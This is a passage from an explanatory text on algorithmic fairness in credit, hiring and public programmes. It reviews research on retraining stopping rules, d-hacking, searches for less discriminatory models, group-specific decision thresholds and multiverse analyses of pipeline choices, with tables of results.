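where *t* is the number of models trained (at least two) and δ is the chance, which the lender chooses, that the limit is ever too low. With δ at 5% and 100 models, the limit is 7.4%.

Suppose a bank spends $2,500 to train and check each model, and values each percentage-point reduction in the approval-rate gap at $10,000. It should stop when it expects one more model to reduce the gap by no more than a quarter of a percentage point.

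| Models trained | Smallest gap so far | Limit on the chance of a better model | Limit on the expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 points | 44% | 3.5 points |
| 50 | 6 points | 13% | 0.79 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 7.4% | 0.37 points |
| 158 | 5 points | 5.0% | 0.25 points |

The bank stops after 158 models. The rule is conservative because it treats any better model as if it had no disparity. If the bank assumes that models become rarer as the gap approaches zero, the largest expected gain halves, and with a gap of five points it can stop after 70 models. Hays and colleagues also tried estimating the typical gain from the models already trained, but this gave slightly worse limits in their tests because the estimate used up part of the permitted chance of error.

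The bank can show this calculation to a court. A court can also work backwards from the stopping point to estimate how much the bank valued a smaller gap. For example, a bank that followed the rule and stopped after 20 models with a gap of five points must have valued each percentage point of reduction at no more than about $1,860.

The rule only shows that more retraining *by the same procedure* isn't worthwhile. A lender could satisfy it with a procedure whose models barely differ and never find out whether another prediction target or better data would have helped. Hays and colleagues suggest that a lender that reaches the stopping point should turn to other parts of the pipeline.

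### Four million models

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on three data sets. Adult is the census income data from earlier sections. The Folktables data come from a census survey and record whether people in Alabama had jobs in 2018. The HMDA data, which lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, record whether New York mortgage applications in 2017 led to loans. The researchers measured disparity as the gap in selection rates between people recorded as white and everyone else.

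The researchers treated each full data set as the population and drew a sample of 3,000 people from it. They trained 5,000 versions of each type of model on different parts of the sample, then measured each version's disparity on the rest of the sample and on the whole population. They repeated this with 45 samples. The table shows the average gap in the population, in percentage points, with the standard deviation in brackets.

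| Model | Adult | Folktables | HMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 9.8 (1.0) | 7.3 (1.5) | 30.0 (2.1) |
| Random forest | 6.0 (1.3) | 3.2 (1.4) | 19.2 (5.2) |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 10.9 (1.3) | 6.3 (1.3) | 19.4 (1.3) |

Disparity often differed by about 20% between the most and least discriminatory versions, while accuracy usually differed by less than 5% between the most and least accurate. Choosing the fairest version therefore reduced accuracy only slightly in most cases. The main exception was the random forest on the mortgage data, where the version with the lowest disparity could be about 5% less accurate.

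A lender can expect less improvement than the 20% spread, which compares the extremes among thousands of models. If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, the smallest gap among 100 versions is about 2.5 standard deviations below the average. For logistic regression on the Adult data, that would be a gap of 7.3 points instead of 9.8. For the random forest on the mortgage data, it would be about six points instead of 19, but accuracy also fell most in this case.

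Most of the improvement came early. After about 60 models, each additional model reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent on average, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten. With the stopping rule, training usually continued for tens of models longer than it would have with full knowledge of the possible models. The number of extra models was larger for logistic regression and on the mortgage data.

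Retraining also helped when combined with a fairness constraint. When Hays and colleagues repeated the experiment with models trained to limit the gap in selection rates, the versions still varied substantially. Further retraining helped less when the limit was stricter.

Hays and colleagues trained about four million models in total, using 138 days of processor time. At commercial rates this would cost about $165, or $0.00004 per model. If the bank in the example counted only that cost, it would have to train tens of billions of models to follow the rule. A sensible stopping point therefore depends on including the cost of the staff time needed to check each model, and on the value the bank places on a smaller gap. The researchers leave both figures to the bank.

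They caution that industrial models may behave differently. A credit lender may have hundreds of thousands or millions of records and up to thousands of features. Models trained on more data should vary less, so retraining should help less, and each model takes more compute to train. A large lender would therefore probably stop sooner and with a smaller improvement.

### Why the best of many models looks better than it is

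A lender can only measure a model's disparity on a limited number of people. Suppose 100 versions of a model all have a true gap of ten points between men's and women's approval rates, and the lender tests each version on a different random sample of 500 men and 500 women. With approval rates near 50%, each measured gap has a standard error of about three points. The smallest of the 100 measured gaps will then be about two points, but that version's gap among new applicants will still be about ten points.

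If the true gaps also vary, part of the apparent improvement is real. For bell-shaped distributions, that part is

*s*² / (*s*² + *n*²),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the true gaps and *n* is the standard error of each measurement. If *s* is one point, a test on 500 people per group leaves about 9% of the apparent improvement. A test on 50,000 per group leaves about 91%. A large lender may therefore find less variation between its models, but it can trust what it finds.

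Laufer and colleagues tested how much of the improvement carries over to new data. They trained 10,000 versions of each model, varying some by resampling the training records and others by changing the random seed. They repeatedly drew 100 versions, each time choosing the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of data and comparing it with the average of the 100 on separate test data. "Utility" in the table is the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate.

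| Adult data | Change in gap | Change in utility | How often the choice also had the smallest gap on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampled | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |
| Random forest, resampled | −1.0 points | +0.012 | 37% |

All four searches reduced the gap on the test data. The random forest improved on both measures, but only by a point or less, and it started with the largest gap of the three model types. On the much smaller German credit data, which had little disparity at the start, no search reduced it significantly. The chosen model had the smallest gap on test data in 0.4% to 1.8% of trials, compared with 1% for a random pick from 100 models.

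Even a lender that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues conclude that punishing companies for having considered and rejected such a model, as some legal scholars have suggested, may be unwise.

The stopping rule has the same problem because it uses measured disparities. Its guarantee assumes that the overstatement of the best model's fairness doesn't shrink as the search continues. Otherwise the true improvement could exceed the measured one. When Hays and colleagues used the true disparities, the rule's limits almost never failed. With measured disparities and δ at 5%, they failed in 16% to 38% of searches on the Folktables data, depending on the type of model, and in up to 48% for models trained with a fairness constraint. They never failed for the ordinary models on the mortgage data. Hays and colleagues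 attribute the failures to the finite pool of models in their simulation and expect the assumption to hold in real use. They may be right, but until someone shows that it holds, a lender shouldn't present the rule's result to a court as 95% certain.

### D-hacking

A company can also, on purpose or by accident, try many models or many splits of its data and report the one that looks fair by chance. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, call this discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, and compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers analyse their data in many ways and report only the analysis that gives a significant result.

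Researchers trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, all with a method meant to equalise approval rates for men and women. They repeated the training on ten random splits of the data.

| Model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on one chosen split |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
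| Support vector machine (finds a boundary between approvals and refusals) | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

Logistic regression has about twice the average gap of any other model, but a company that reported only the chosen split could present it as the fairest of the four. On the German credit data, logistic regression again had the largest average gap, 9.2 points, and again looked the fairest on one split, with a gap of 0.8 points.

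A held-out sample from the same population doesn't protect against a change in the applicants. In another test, the researchers trained models in Boston's Suffolk County and applied them to a more rural area nearby. The random forest's gap was the smallest in Suffolk County, at 1.0 points, but rose to 5.9 in the more rural area. The support vector machine's gap rose only from 1.1 to 2.7.

Black, Gillis and Hall recommend that developers announce their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. They point out that courts have long required plaintiffs to show that a disparity isn't due to chance, and argue that a company claiming its model is fair should meet a similar standard.

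Plaintiffs can d-hack too. Suppose two models looked equally fair before launch and the bank picked one arbitrarily. Once applicants have gone through the system, a plaintiff can calculate that the other would have had a smaller gap, even though the bank couldn't have known this when it chose. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that a court trying to establish past wrongdoing should judge models on the data available before launch. The newer data are also useful if the aim is to improve future decisions.

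By the time of a lawsuit, there may be no unseen data on which to compare the models. Laufer and colleagues conclude that no measurement alone can settle whether a model is a less discriminatory alternative. Under their definition, a model qualifies if someone could reasonably *project* that it will be as accurate on new applicants, with a significantly smaller gap. This is easy to judge for two versions of the same type of model. If a plaintiff proposes replacing a simple logistic regression with a complicated neural network, a court should be more sceptical, because the network may only have memorised the old data.

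### Deliberate search among near-equal models

Retraining produces a fairer model only by chance. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, measured how much fairer the fairest model at a given accuracy can be than a typical one.

The method starts from an estimate of the Bayes-optimal model, which approves everyone with a better than even chance of a good outcome. Reversing one of its decisions adds |2*p* − 1| expected errors, where *p* is the person's chance of a good outcome, so the reversals that add the fewest are those where *p* is closest to 50%. To equalise approval rates, the method starts with these cases, reversing approvals in the group with the higher rate and refusals in the other, until it has closed the gap or reached the permitted loss of accuracy.

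On the German credit data and on a set of 184,308 health records, this eliminated the gap in selection rates while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On the Adult data, eliminating the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. Models drawn at random from those within the same accuracy limit were on average much less fair. Choosing the fairest of several random models sometimes helped. On the German data, with a limit of two percentage points, the fairest of 40 would have had a 46% smaller gap than the most accurate model. On the health data, random draws achieved little unless the researchers considered only linear models.

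They also show that with enough records, the average model within an accuracy limit loses nearly as much accuracy as the limit allows. A lender that allows a loss of two points should therefore expect most qualifying models to be almost two points less accurate.

A lender can't lawfully copy the deliberate search, however, because it reverses decisions according to each person's group. That amounts to setting a separate cutoff for each group, which is disparate treatment. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that they search all possible lists of decisions, not models that a company could train. Their results are better read as an estimate of how much disparity a small loss of accuracy could remove than as a forecast of what a lawful search would find.

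Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, even when the lender knows every applicant's true chance of repaying. (Dai and colleagues have a fast method because they solve a special case, in which the program decides on each person separately.) But Laufer and colleagues also prove that, with the same knowledge, a lender can quickly get as close to the best solution as it likes. If the law required an alternative to be noticeably better, a lender within that margin would meet that standard, so the difficulty of finding the perfect model is a poor reason not to look. The proof doesn't show that a lender can learn such a model from limited data.

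### Refused applicants

The selective labels problem also affects which versions a lender judges accurate enough to keep. A lender that knows only the outcomes of its own loans may reject a version that approves good borrowers whom the old model refused, or keep one that approves bad borrowers.

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, combine a deliberate search with estimates of the missing outcomes. Their method minimises disparity subject to a limit on loss, such as 1% above the current model's, whereas most fairness methods minimise loss subject to a limit on disparity. They argue that a lender can more easily say what default rate it will tolerate than what gap between groups is acceptable.

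The method predicts how refused applicants would have turned out from the outcomes of approved applicants with similar features. This works only if the recorded features explain the earlier decisions. If loan officers also refused people because of something they learned in an interview, the refused applicants may be riskier than approved applicants with the same records, which would make the estimates too optimistic.

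The method can find the smallest and largest disparity among models within the loss limit, so an auditor can see where the current model falls in that range. Coston and colleagues used it to build a credit model with smaller disparities than the existing one. They also audited COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and found that its disparity between Black and white defendants was larger than that of any model within the loss limit.

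### Models that are too expensive to retrain

Retraining a small credit model costs very little, but some employers use large models to assess job applications and video interviews, and a rejected applicant could hardly afford to train even one. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a few small models to estimate what a large one could achieve.

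The plaintiff trains small models with different penalties on the gap in selection rates, and plots each model's loss against its gap. The lowest points form a curve, the Pareto frontier for small models. Cen and colleagues derive a formula for this frontier that has the form

loss = *a* + *b* / *N*^*c* + *b* / *D*^*d* + *f*(gap),

where *N* is the size of the model, *D* is the number of training records, and the other letters are constants that the plaintiff estimates. The function *f*, which has three more constants, gives the curve its shape. Because *N* and *D* don't appear in *f*, a larger model or more data lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. If closing the gap from 20 points to ten adds 0.01 to the loss of a small model, it should add 0.01 to the loss of a large one too.

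The plaintiff enters the size of the employer's model and the amount of data used to train it into the formula. If the resulting curve passes well to the left of the employer's model, a model with the same loss and a smaller gap should exist. The formula has seven constants, so seven small models are enough in principle to fit it. The employer would have to disclose the size of its model, the amount of training data, and small samples of its training and test data, but not the model itself.

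The formula depends on strong assumptions, including that being in the disadvantaged group lowers each member's underlying score by the same amount. Cen and colleagues tested it only on artificial data, with 10,000 records and 20 features. The predicted curves matched the real ones well but not perfectly, even though the researchers broke one assumption by making group membership depend on the features. They varied the size of the models but not the amount of data, and trained 300 models for each curve, far more than seven. They found that quite different sets of constants fitted the same points, so an employer's expert could fit another curve that puts the employer's model closer to the frontier. For now the method seems more useful for persuading a judge to order access to the model, a use Cen and colleagues suggest, than for proving that a better model exists.

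### When a random seed decides who gets a loan

Suppose 60 of 100 equally accurate versions would approve a woman's application, and the bank keeps one of the other 40. If the versions differ only in their random seeds, nothing about her explains why she was refused. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, object that research on multiplicity concentrates on average results and neglects people in her position. Explanations also vary between versions, so the reasons the bank gives her might not have applied under another seed. If she follows the bank's advice and applies again, an updated model may still refuse her.

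The problem gets worse when many organisations use the same model. If one employer's model arbitrarily rejects an applicant, she can try another employer. But if all employers buy the same software, the same arbitrary choice excludes her everywhere.

This objection applies equally to a bank that trains only one model, since that model also depends on a random seed. Choosing the version with the smallest gap between groups at least gives the bank a reason for its choice. But that reason is about groups, and it doesn't explain to an individual applicant why she was denied a loan that another version would have approved.

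Some groups may also face more of this uncertainty than others. Ganesh and colleagues cite several studies that found such differences, and argue that under Canadian law a hiring model could be discriminatory because its decisions are more arbitrary for a protected group. Comparing selection rates wouldn't reveal this, since two groups could have equal rates in every version of the model even if the people selected stayed mostly the same in one group and changed between versions in the other.

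A bank can record how often each applicant's decision changes across the versions it has already trained, then compare the rates between groups. It could send applicants whose decisions change often to a loan officer, or average the scores of many versions so that no single random seed matters much. But averaged models differ much less from one another, so the bank would have fewer distinct models to choose from when looking for the least discriminatory one.

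## Setting decision thresholds after training: public programmes with limited places

A developer can also leave a model unchanged and set a different decision threshold for each group. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Machine learning for public policy*, tested this on four problems in which an organisation uses a model to choose who gets a fixed number of places. They had worked with government agencies on three of these, and built the fourth from public data so that others could repeat the analysis.

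| Setting | What the model predicts | Records, and share with that outcome | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | 61,192 people, 12% | 500 | White, Black and Hispanic people |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Safety violation within a year | 4,593 properties, 43% | 500 | Areas with median incomes above and below $55,000 |
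| School dropout, El Salvador | Not returning to school next year | 801,242 students, 25% | 10,000 | Students much older than their classmates, and others |
| Classroom fundraising, DonorsChoose | Request not fully funded within four months | 210,310 requests, 24% | 1,000 | Schools with more and less poverty |

Johnson County wanted to offer help to people with a history of mental health needs before they returned to jail. San Jose has too few inspectors to visit every apartment building each year. El Salvador's education ministry can't afford to support every student at risk of dropping out. For DonorsChoose, an American website where teachers ask for donations, the researchers imagined a service that would review requests likely to fail.

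A programme with 500 places needs the 500 people it chooses to be true cases, meaning people who would otherwise have the bad outcome, but it doesn't need correct predictions about everybody. The researchers therefore measured precision, the share of those chosen who are true cases. To assess fairness, they compared true positive rates, the share of each group's true cases that the programme reaches. They chose this measure because such a programme mainly harms people who needed help and were left out.

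### Choosing how many people to take from each group

The method has four steps:

1. Rank the people in a past cohort by score, separately for each group.
2. Go down each list and note, at every person, what share of the group's true cases the list has found so far.
3. Merge the lists in order of that share, lowest first, and fill the places from the top.
4. Count how many people came from each group, and take the same numbers of highest-scoring people from the next cohort.

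Suppose a programme has 500 places, and a past cohort contained 1,000 true cases in group A and 500 in group B.

| Rule | People chosen: A, B | True cases reached: A, B | True positive rate: A, B | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 highest scores | 400, 100 | 300, 75 | 30%, 15% | 75% |
| Equal true positive rates | 320, 180 | 248, 124 | 24.8%, 24.8% | 74.4% |

Moving 80 places from group A to group B means the programme reaches three fewer true cases, because the last 80 people on group A's original list included 52 and the next 80 on group B's list include 49. The programme then takes the top 320 people from group A and the top 180 from group B in the next cohort. Fixing these numbers, rather than the cutoff scores, keeps the total at 500 even if scores drift.

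In the income study of tax audits, adjusting thresholds failed because it barely changed who was at the top of the list. This method avoids that problem by balancing the groups within the list that the programme will use.

### The effect on gaps and precision

Before any adjustment, the models in Kansas reached a 50% larger share of true cases among white people than among others. In El Salvador, the difference between groups was as large as 250%. A later paper by the same researchers, *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021), also found substantial gaps in all four settings, but gives a lower range of 30% to 100%.

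The adjustment removed the gap entirely in most cases, and the researchers found little difference in precision in any of the four settings. These results come from later cohorts than those used to train the models and set the numbers. In Kansas, white people's true positive rate was 40% to 100% higher than Black people's before the adjustment, depending on the cohort, and nearly equal afterwards. The gap between white and Hispanic people also narrowed but varied more, since Hispanic people made up only about 11% of each cohort. In a test on one Kansas cohort, Rodolfa and colleagues adjusted every model they had trained, and precision fell by 0.06 points on average. The El Salvador results are the least certain because there were only five cohorts, one of which had little disparity to begin with.

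Lamba and colleagues tried other methods on the same four problems, with much less success.

| Setting | Leaving out the group attribute | Resampling the training data | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | Slightly less fair | No version was fair | Slightly fairer |
| San Jose | No effect | No version was fair | Slightly fairer |
| El Salvador | Fairer, with a moderate loss of precision | Many versions were fairer | Clearly less fair |
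| DonorsChoose | Fairer, but a gap remained | Many versions were fairer | Slightly fairer |

Constrained training fails here for the same reason as in the tax study. It equalises error rates at the model's own cutoff, usually a score of 0.5, not at the much higher cutoff that selects 500 people. The researchers don't consider this a fault in the training method, because its designers meant it for other uses.

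Choosing the fairest of the models already trained closed the gap between the groups' true positive rates on DonorsChoose, but lost nearly half the precision. In Kansas the ratio between those rates was still 1.27 even after a large loss of precision, and in San Jose the gap didn't shrink at all. These results look worse than those from retraining in the previous section, but the retraining experiments measured gaps in selection rates, and accuracy over everybody rather than precision at the top of a list.

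The researchers also tried choosing the best model separately for each group before setting the number of places each group would get. This was no more precise, and it worked badly for Hispanic people in Kansas. There were so few of them to test on that theTEST results of the chosen model overstated how well it worked. The estimate of how many true cases it would find per place was therefore too high, and the group was given too few places. The problem faded when the researchers resampled the data so that Hispanic people made up more than a fifth of the population.

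### Why equal reach cost so little

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that when a programme can serve only a small part of the people who need it, many of those people score just below the threshold as well as just above it, so swapping people near the threshold from one group for people from another loses little precision. They expect larger losses in programmes with more places, where the threshold lies among people at lower risk and closing a gap takes more swaps, and also when the model predicts much less well for one group. These are hypotheses, and in Kansas precision stayed essentially the same for every list length they tried.

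In an earlier project in Los Angeles, a fairness adjustment caused a small but visible loss of precision. The project, described in *Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020), helped the City Attorney's office predict which people with repeated minor offences would soon have a new case, so that staff could plan treatment or other services in advance. The office had time to prepare about 150 plans. Of the 150 people with the highest scores, 109 had a new case or jail booking within six months (a precision of 72.7%), but Hispanic people were under-represented. Equalising true positive rates across groups reduced the number to 106 (70.7%).

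With 150 places for 18,374 true cases, the office could reach fewer than 1% of them however it allocated the places. It could avoid taking places from anyone by expanding the programme. Raising every group to the highest group's rate this way would have required 218 plans.

Black people returned to the system more often than white people, so equal true positive rates would help both groups proportionally and leave the difference between them in place. As a more ambitious option, the team also suggested making each group's true positive rate proportional to how often its members return, which would direct more help to the groups with the highest return rates. With 150 places, this had the same precision as equal rates. Choosing between the two is a policy decision.

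Equal access to places also doesn't guarantee equal benefit. Lamba and colleagues point out that staff may override a model's recommendations, and that after-school tutoring does little to help a student who works in the afternoon.

### Equalized odds and random decisions

The programmes needed to equalise only one rate, so one threshold for each group was enough. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, and a single threshold for each group usually can't equalise both rates.

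In 2016, Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a solution that sometimes makes decisions at random. Suppose a bank's threshold for women approves 74% of those who would repay and 18% of those who would default. The model works better for men, and one threshold approves 80% of the repayers and 10% of the defaulters. No threshold for men gives 74% and 18%, but the bank can get there by choosing a fifth of the men at random and deciding their applications by tossing a coin:

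true positive rate = 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%,

false positive rate = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%.

More generally, each threshold gives a pair of rates, which is a point on a graph. Mixing thresholds at random gives every point on the straight lines between them, so each group has a whole region of achievable points. The method looks at the area where the groups' regions overlap and selects the point with the lowest expected loss:

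The expected cost per applicant is (cost of a wrong approval × share who default × false positive rate) + (cost of a wrong refusal × share who repay × (1 − true positive rate)).

In the example, the coin worsens decisions about men without improving those about women. Strict equality can worsen decisions about every group except the one for which the model works worst. A small tolerance may remove the need for randomness. If the bank accepted gaps of up to eight percentage points, it could use the two thresholds as they are. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) provides a program that finds the best thresholds for any tolerance.

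### A comparison on an equal footing

Hundreds of later papers proposed improving on this method by changing the training data or objective. Cruz and Hardt argue that many of their comparisons with it were unfair. Researchers often required the threshold method to achieve exact equality between groups while allowing their own method a small gap, and some started with a more accurate underlying model for their own method.

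To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" each model by choosing the group thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring any gap. Suppose a fairness-trained model is 80% accurate with a gap of five points, and an ordinary model is 82% accurate with a gap of 20, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the fairness-trained model's accuracy only to 81%, the ordinary model has the better scores. Adjusting the ordinary model's thresholds to leave a gap of five points should give at least 80% accuracy.

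They tested this on five sets of American census survey data, of 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, and on a health survey with about 49,000 records. They used four standard types of model, alone and combined with five fairness methods, which made 20 combinations. For each of 11 evaluation tasks, they trained 50 versions of every combination, 11,000 in total. They took the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy, adjusted its thresholds to every level of disparity, and compared it with all the others on held-out data.

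The adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity, within the margin of error. It also took less computing. One of the better training methods, a version of the reductions approach described earlier, took at least ten times as long as training the ordinary model.

On three of the census data sets, a fairness method produced the model that was most accurate after unprocessing. Such methods can therefore be useful, but in these cases their advantage came from better scores, and adjusting the thresholds preserved it.

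The result concerns which method loses the least accuracy in reaching a given level of equality. Even the best method can lose some, and the most accurate models in the study generally had large gaps between groups. Adjusting thresholds probably did best because models trained on a million rows of tabular data have scores close to Bayes-optimal, so changing anything else would gain little. Cruz and Hardt didn't test images or text, the margin of error was wide on the smaller health survey, and other researchers have constructed cases in which adjusting thresholds is not the best method.

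### When adjusted thresholds widen a gap

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applied a widely used open-source tool, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, to 21 combinations of model and data set, and measured the largest gap in selection rates between any two groups. The tool narrowed the gap in nine of the 14 combinations where the gap started above 20 percentage points, but widened it in three of the four where it started below five points.

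All five failures among the large gaps reversed under one of two checks on the measurements. The first check, which excludes groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, reversed four of them. The test set for COMPAS, the reoffending score, contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A group of one has a selection rate of either 0% or 100%, so a single decision can determine the largest gap. With every group included, the adjustment appeared to widen the gap for logistic regression from 54.5 points to 71.4. Among groups of at least 30, which contained over 99% of the defendants, it narrowed the gap from 38.5 points to 18.7.

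The second check is to choose the thresholds on data that the model has not seen. The tool had set them on the training data, which a random forest can memorise almost perfectly. Its scores are far more confident for those data than for new people, so thresholds that equalise the groups in training don't do so afterwards. On a small set of student records, the random forest's gap grew from 23.5 points to 36.3 with thresholds chosen on the training data, but fell to 0.7 when a quarter of those data were set aside for choosing them. For the other two types of model, setting data aside narrowed the gap less than using the training data did, perhaps because less was left for training. Rodolfa and colleagues had already taken this precaution by setting their numbers on a later cohort than the one used for training.

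The count of 14 also includes one set of law-school records twice. Without the duplicate, and before either check, the tool succeeded in six of 11 pairs or seven of 12, depending on which version of the records is kept.

The damage in the pairs with small gaps was minor, with increases of 0.1 to 2.2 points. Some of these gaps were small only because the models predicted the outcome for almost nobody. One model of consumer loans predicted default for fewer than 4% of borrowers, so the gap in percentage points was small even though the model flagged the poorest quarter 2.8 times as often as the richest. This was the only pair of the four that counted as an improvement, although after the adjustment the model flagged about 40% of every income group, twice the actual default rate.

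The jump to 40% happened because the tool also changed the objective. The original models used a threshold of 50%, while the tool maximised balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and repayers equal weight however rare defaulters are. This change also makes the losses in accuracy hard to interpret. On the law-school records, the gap fell from about 34 points to one point or slightly more for both gradient-boosted trees and a random forest, but the trees lost 16 points of accuracy and the forest lost one. The study didn't separate the accuracy lost by equalising the groups from the accuracy lost by changing the objective.

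### Open thresholds or a model blind to the group

Developers who want to avoid using a person's group openly when making decisions often use it only in training, through a penalty or constraint. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that this can be worse than using group openly, both for accuracy and for the people it is supposed to help.

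As explained earlier, setting a separate threshold for each group is the most accurate way to equalise selection rates. A model without access to group membership has to infer it from other features. If those features identify the group completely, the model can in effect apply separate thresholds. If they identify it only partly, the model favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group, even in ways that have nothing to do with the decision.

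Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with invented hiring data. Past employers hired purely on experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women five, and women had longer hair. A model trained to equalise hiring rates learned to favour long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience, whom the old rule would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom the old rule would have rejected.

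They found a milder version of this effect in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Constrained training then raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 0.71 to 0.78. But it also changed 43 applicants from admitted to rejected, including five women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. Separate thresholds for men and women achieved a slightly higher ratio at the same accuracy, and a ratio of about 1 when accuracy was allowed to fall by less than one further percentage point.

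On four of five public data sets, separate thresholds brought the ratio to about 1 while matching the constrained model's accuracy. On the fifth, the census income data, the ratio was 0.53 with separate thresholds and 0.29 with the constrained model. The comparison on credit-card data favours the thresholds, because the constrained model had lost eight points of accuracy there and the thresholds were allowed to lose as much. The experiments tested only one training method. The proof is more general, but it assumes that the developer knows everyone's true probability.

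The legal objection is that a lender that sets thresholds by race or sex commits disparate treatment, even if doing so improves accuracy. Lipton and colleagues set the law aside when they list the advantages of thresholds, though they think a model that infers a person's group from other features deserves as much legal suspicion as one that uses the group directly. They also accept that favouring one group may be discrimination in some settings. The legal problem is less direct for programmes that don't divide people by race or sex. In three of the four public programmes, the groups depended on neighbourhood income, school poverty or being old for one's grade.

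Other critics object on moral grounds that separate thresholds treat people with the same risk differently. In the Los Angeles study, Rodolfa and colleagues answer that choosing a fairer but less predictive model does this too, because somebody who would have qualified under the more predictive model loses a place. That is true, but under a single model with a single threshold, two people with the same record get the same decision, while under group thresholds they may not. However, officials can state a group threshold openly and argue about where it should be, whereas the women with short hair would have had trouble finding out why they were rejected.

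## Searching several steps of the pipeline together

Most of the changes so far altered only one step of the pipeline, but steps can interact. A way of filling in missing incomes that helps women at one cutoff may hurt them at another, and a developer who tests one step at a time won't find out. With five steps and four options for each, testing every combination takes 1,024 models, compared with 16 for changing one step at a time.

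### Nine design decisions and 61,440 models

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (*One Model Many Scores*, 2024) trained a model for every combination of nine design decisions. The models use census survey data to predict which Americans under 65 with incomes below $30,000 have public health insurance. The approach, multiverse analysis, comes from psychology, where researchers rerun an analysis under every plausible set of choices to see how much the result depends on those choices.

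| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Features left out | None, race, sex, or both |
| Racial groups left out of the training data | None, the smallest, the two smallest, all but the two largest, or "some other race" |
| Rescaling of numbers | Yes or no |
| Age | As recorded, ten-year bands, or three or four equal-sized groups |
| Income | As recorded, $10,000 bands, or three or four equal-sized groups |
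| Encoding of ordered categories | One-hot or numbered |
| Type of model | Logistic regression, elastic net (which keeps the weights in a weighted sum small), random forest, or gradient-boosted trees |
| Split into training and test data | Random, or balanced by outcome, by race or by both |
| Cutoff | A score of 0.5, or whatever score puts the lowest 10% or 25% of people below it |

The number of combinations is 4 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 61,440. For each model, Simson and colleagues measured the largest gap in true or false positive rates between any two of nine racial groups. The gap ranged from 0 to 1, the widest range possible, while most models had similar F1 scores. The correlation between F1 and the gap was 0.15, which they see as an opportunity to make models fairer without losing performance.

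Two decisions explained most of the variation. The method of splitting the data accounted for 37.5% of it, the cutoff for 8.1%, and their interaction for 31.3%. Every other decision or combination accounted for less than 1%. The next table gives the average gap.

| Split | Cutoff at a score of 0.5 | Lowest 25% below the cutoff | Lowest 10% below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced by outcome | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
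| The other three ways | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.41 to 0.58 | 0.21 to 0.25 |

The 10% cutoff is the worst of the three if the developer balances the split by outcome, but the best with any other split. A developer who tested cutoffs under only one kind of split could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

The split has a surprisingly large effect, given that its main purpose is to set data aside for testing. The smallest racial group makes up 0.01% of the records, so a few people can determine the largest gap. Different splits put different members of that group in the test data, so much of the effect may come from changes in the measurement rather than in the models. The researchers repeated the analysis with five random seeds and found a similar spread and ranking of decisions, but that doesn't settle the question, because each repetition still compared the four ways of splitting on different test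 data.

Their second experiment makes this explanation more plausible. They took the finished models and varied only the evaluation, in 28 ways, such as testing on one city or comparing white people with everybody else instead of comparing all nine groups. For 94.5% of the models, the measured gap varied by at least 0.9. One typical model had a gap of 0.64 across the nine groups and 0.02 between white people and everybody else.

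F1 is also a poor guide to performance here. Suppose 40% of people have public insurance and a model predicts that everybody does. The model is only 40% accurate, and it shows no gap between groups because it makes the same prediction for everyone. Yet its F1 is 0.57, close to the best score in the study (0.598). The 10% cutoff has a similar but milder effect, predicting insurance for nine people in ten. Simson and colleagues did find a slight trade-off with fairness when they used balanced accuracy, on which a model that predicts insurance for everybody would score 50%.

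They warn developers not to simply pick the fairest of the 61,440 models, and recommend using the results to decide which choices to examine more closely. Developers may not need to train every model to do this. A random 1% of the models, about 614, was enough to identify the important decisions almost perfectly, though the ranking of minor ones was unreliable.

### Adding a second and third fix

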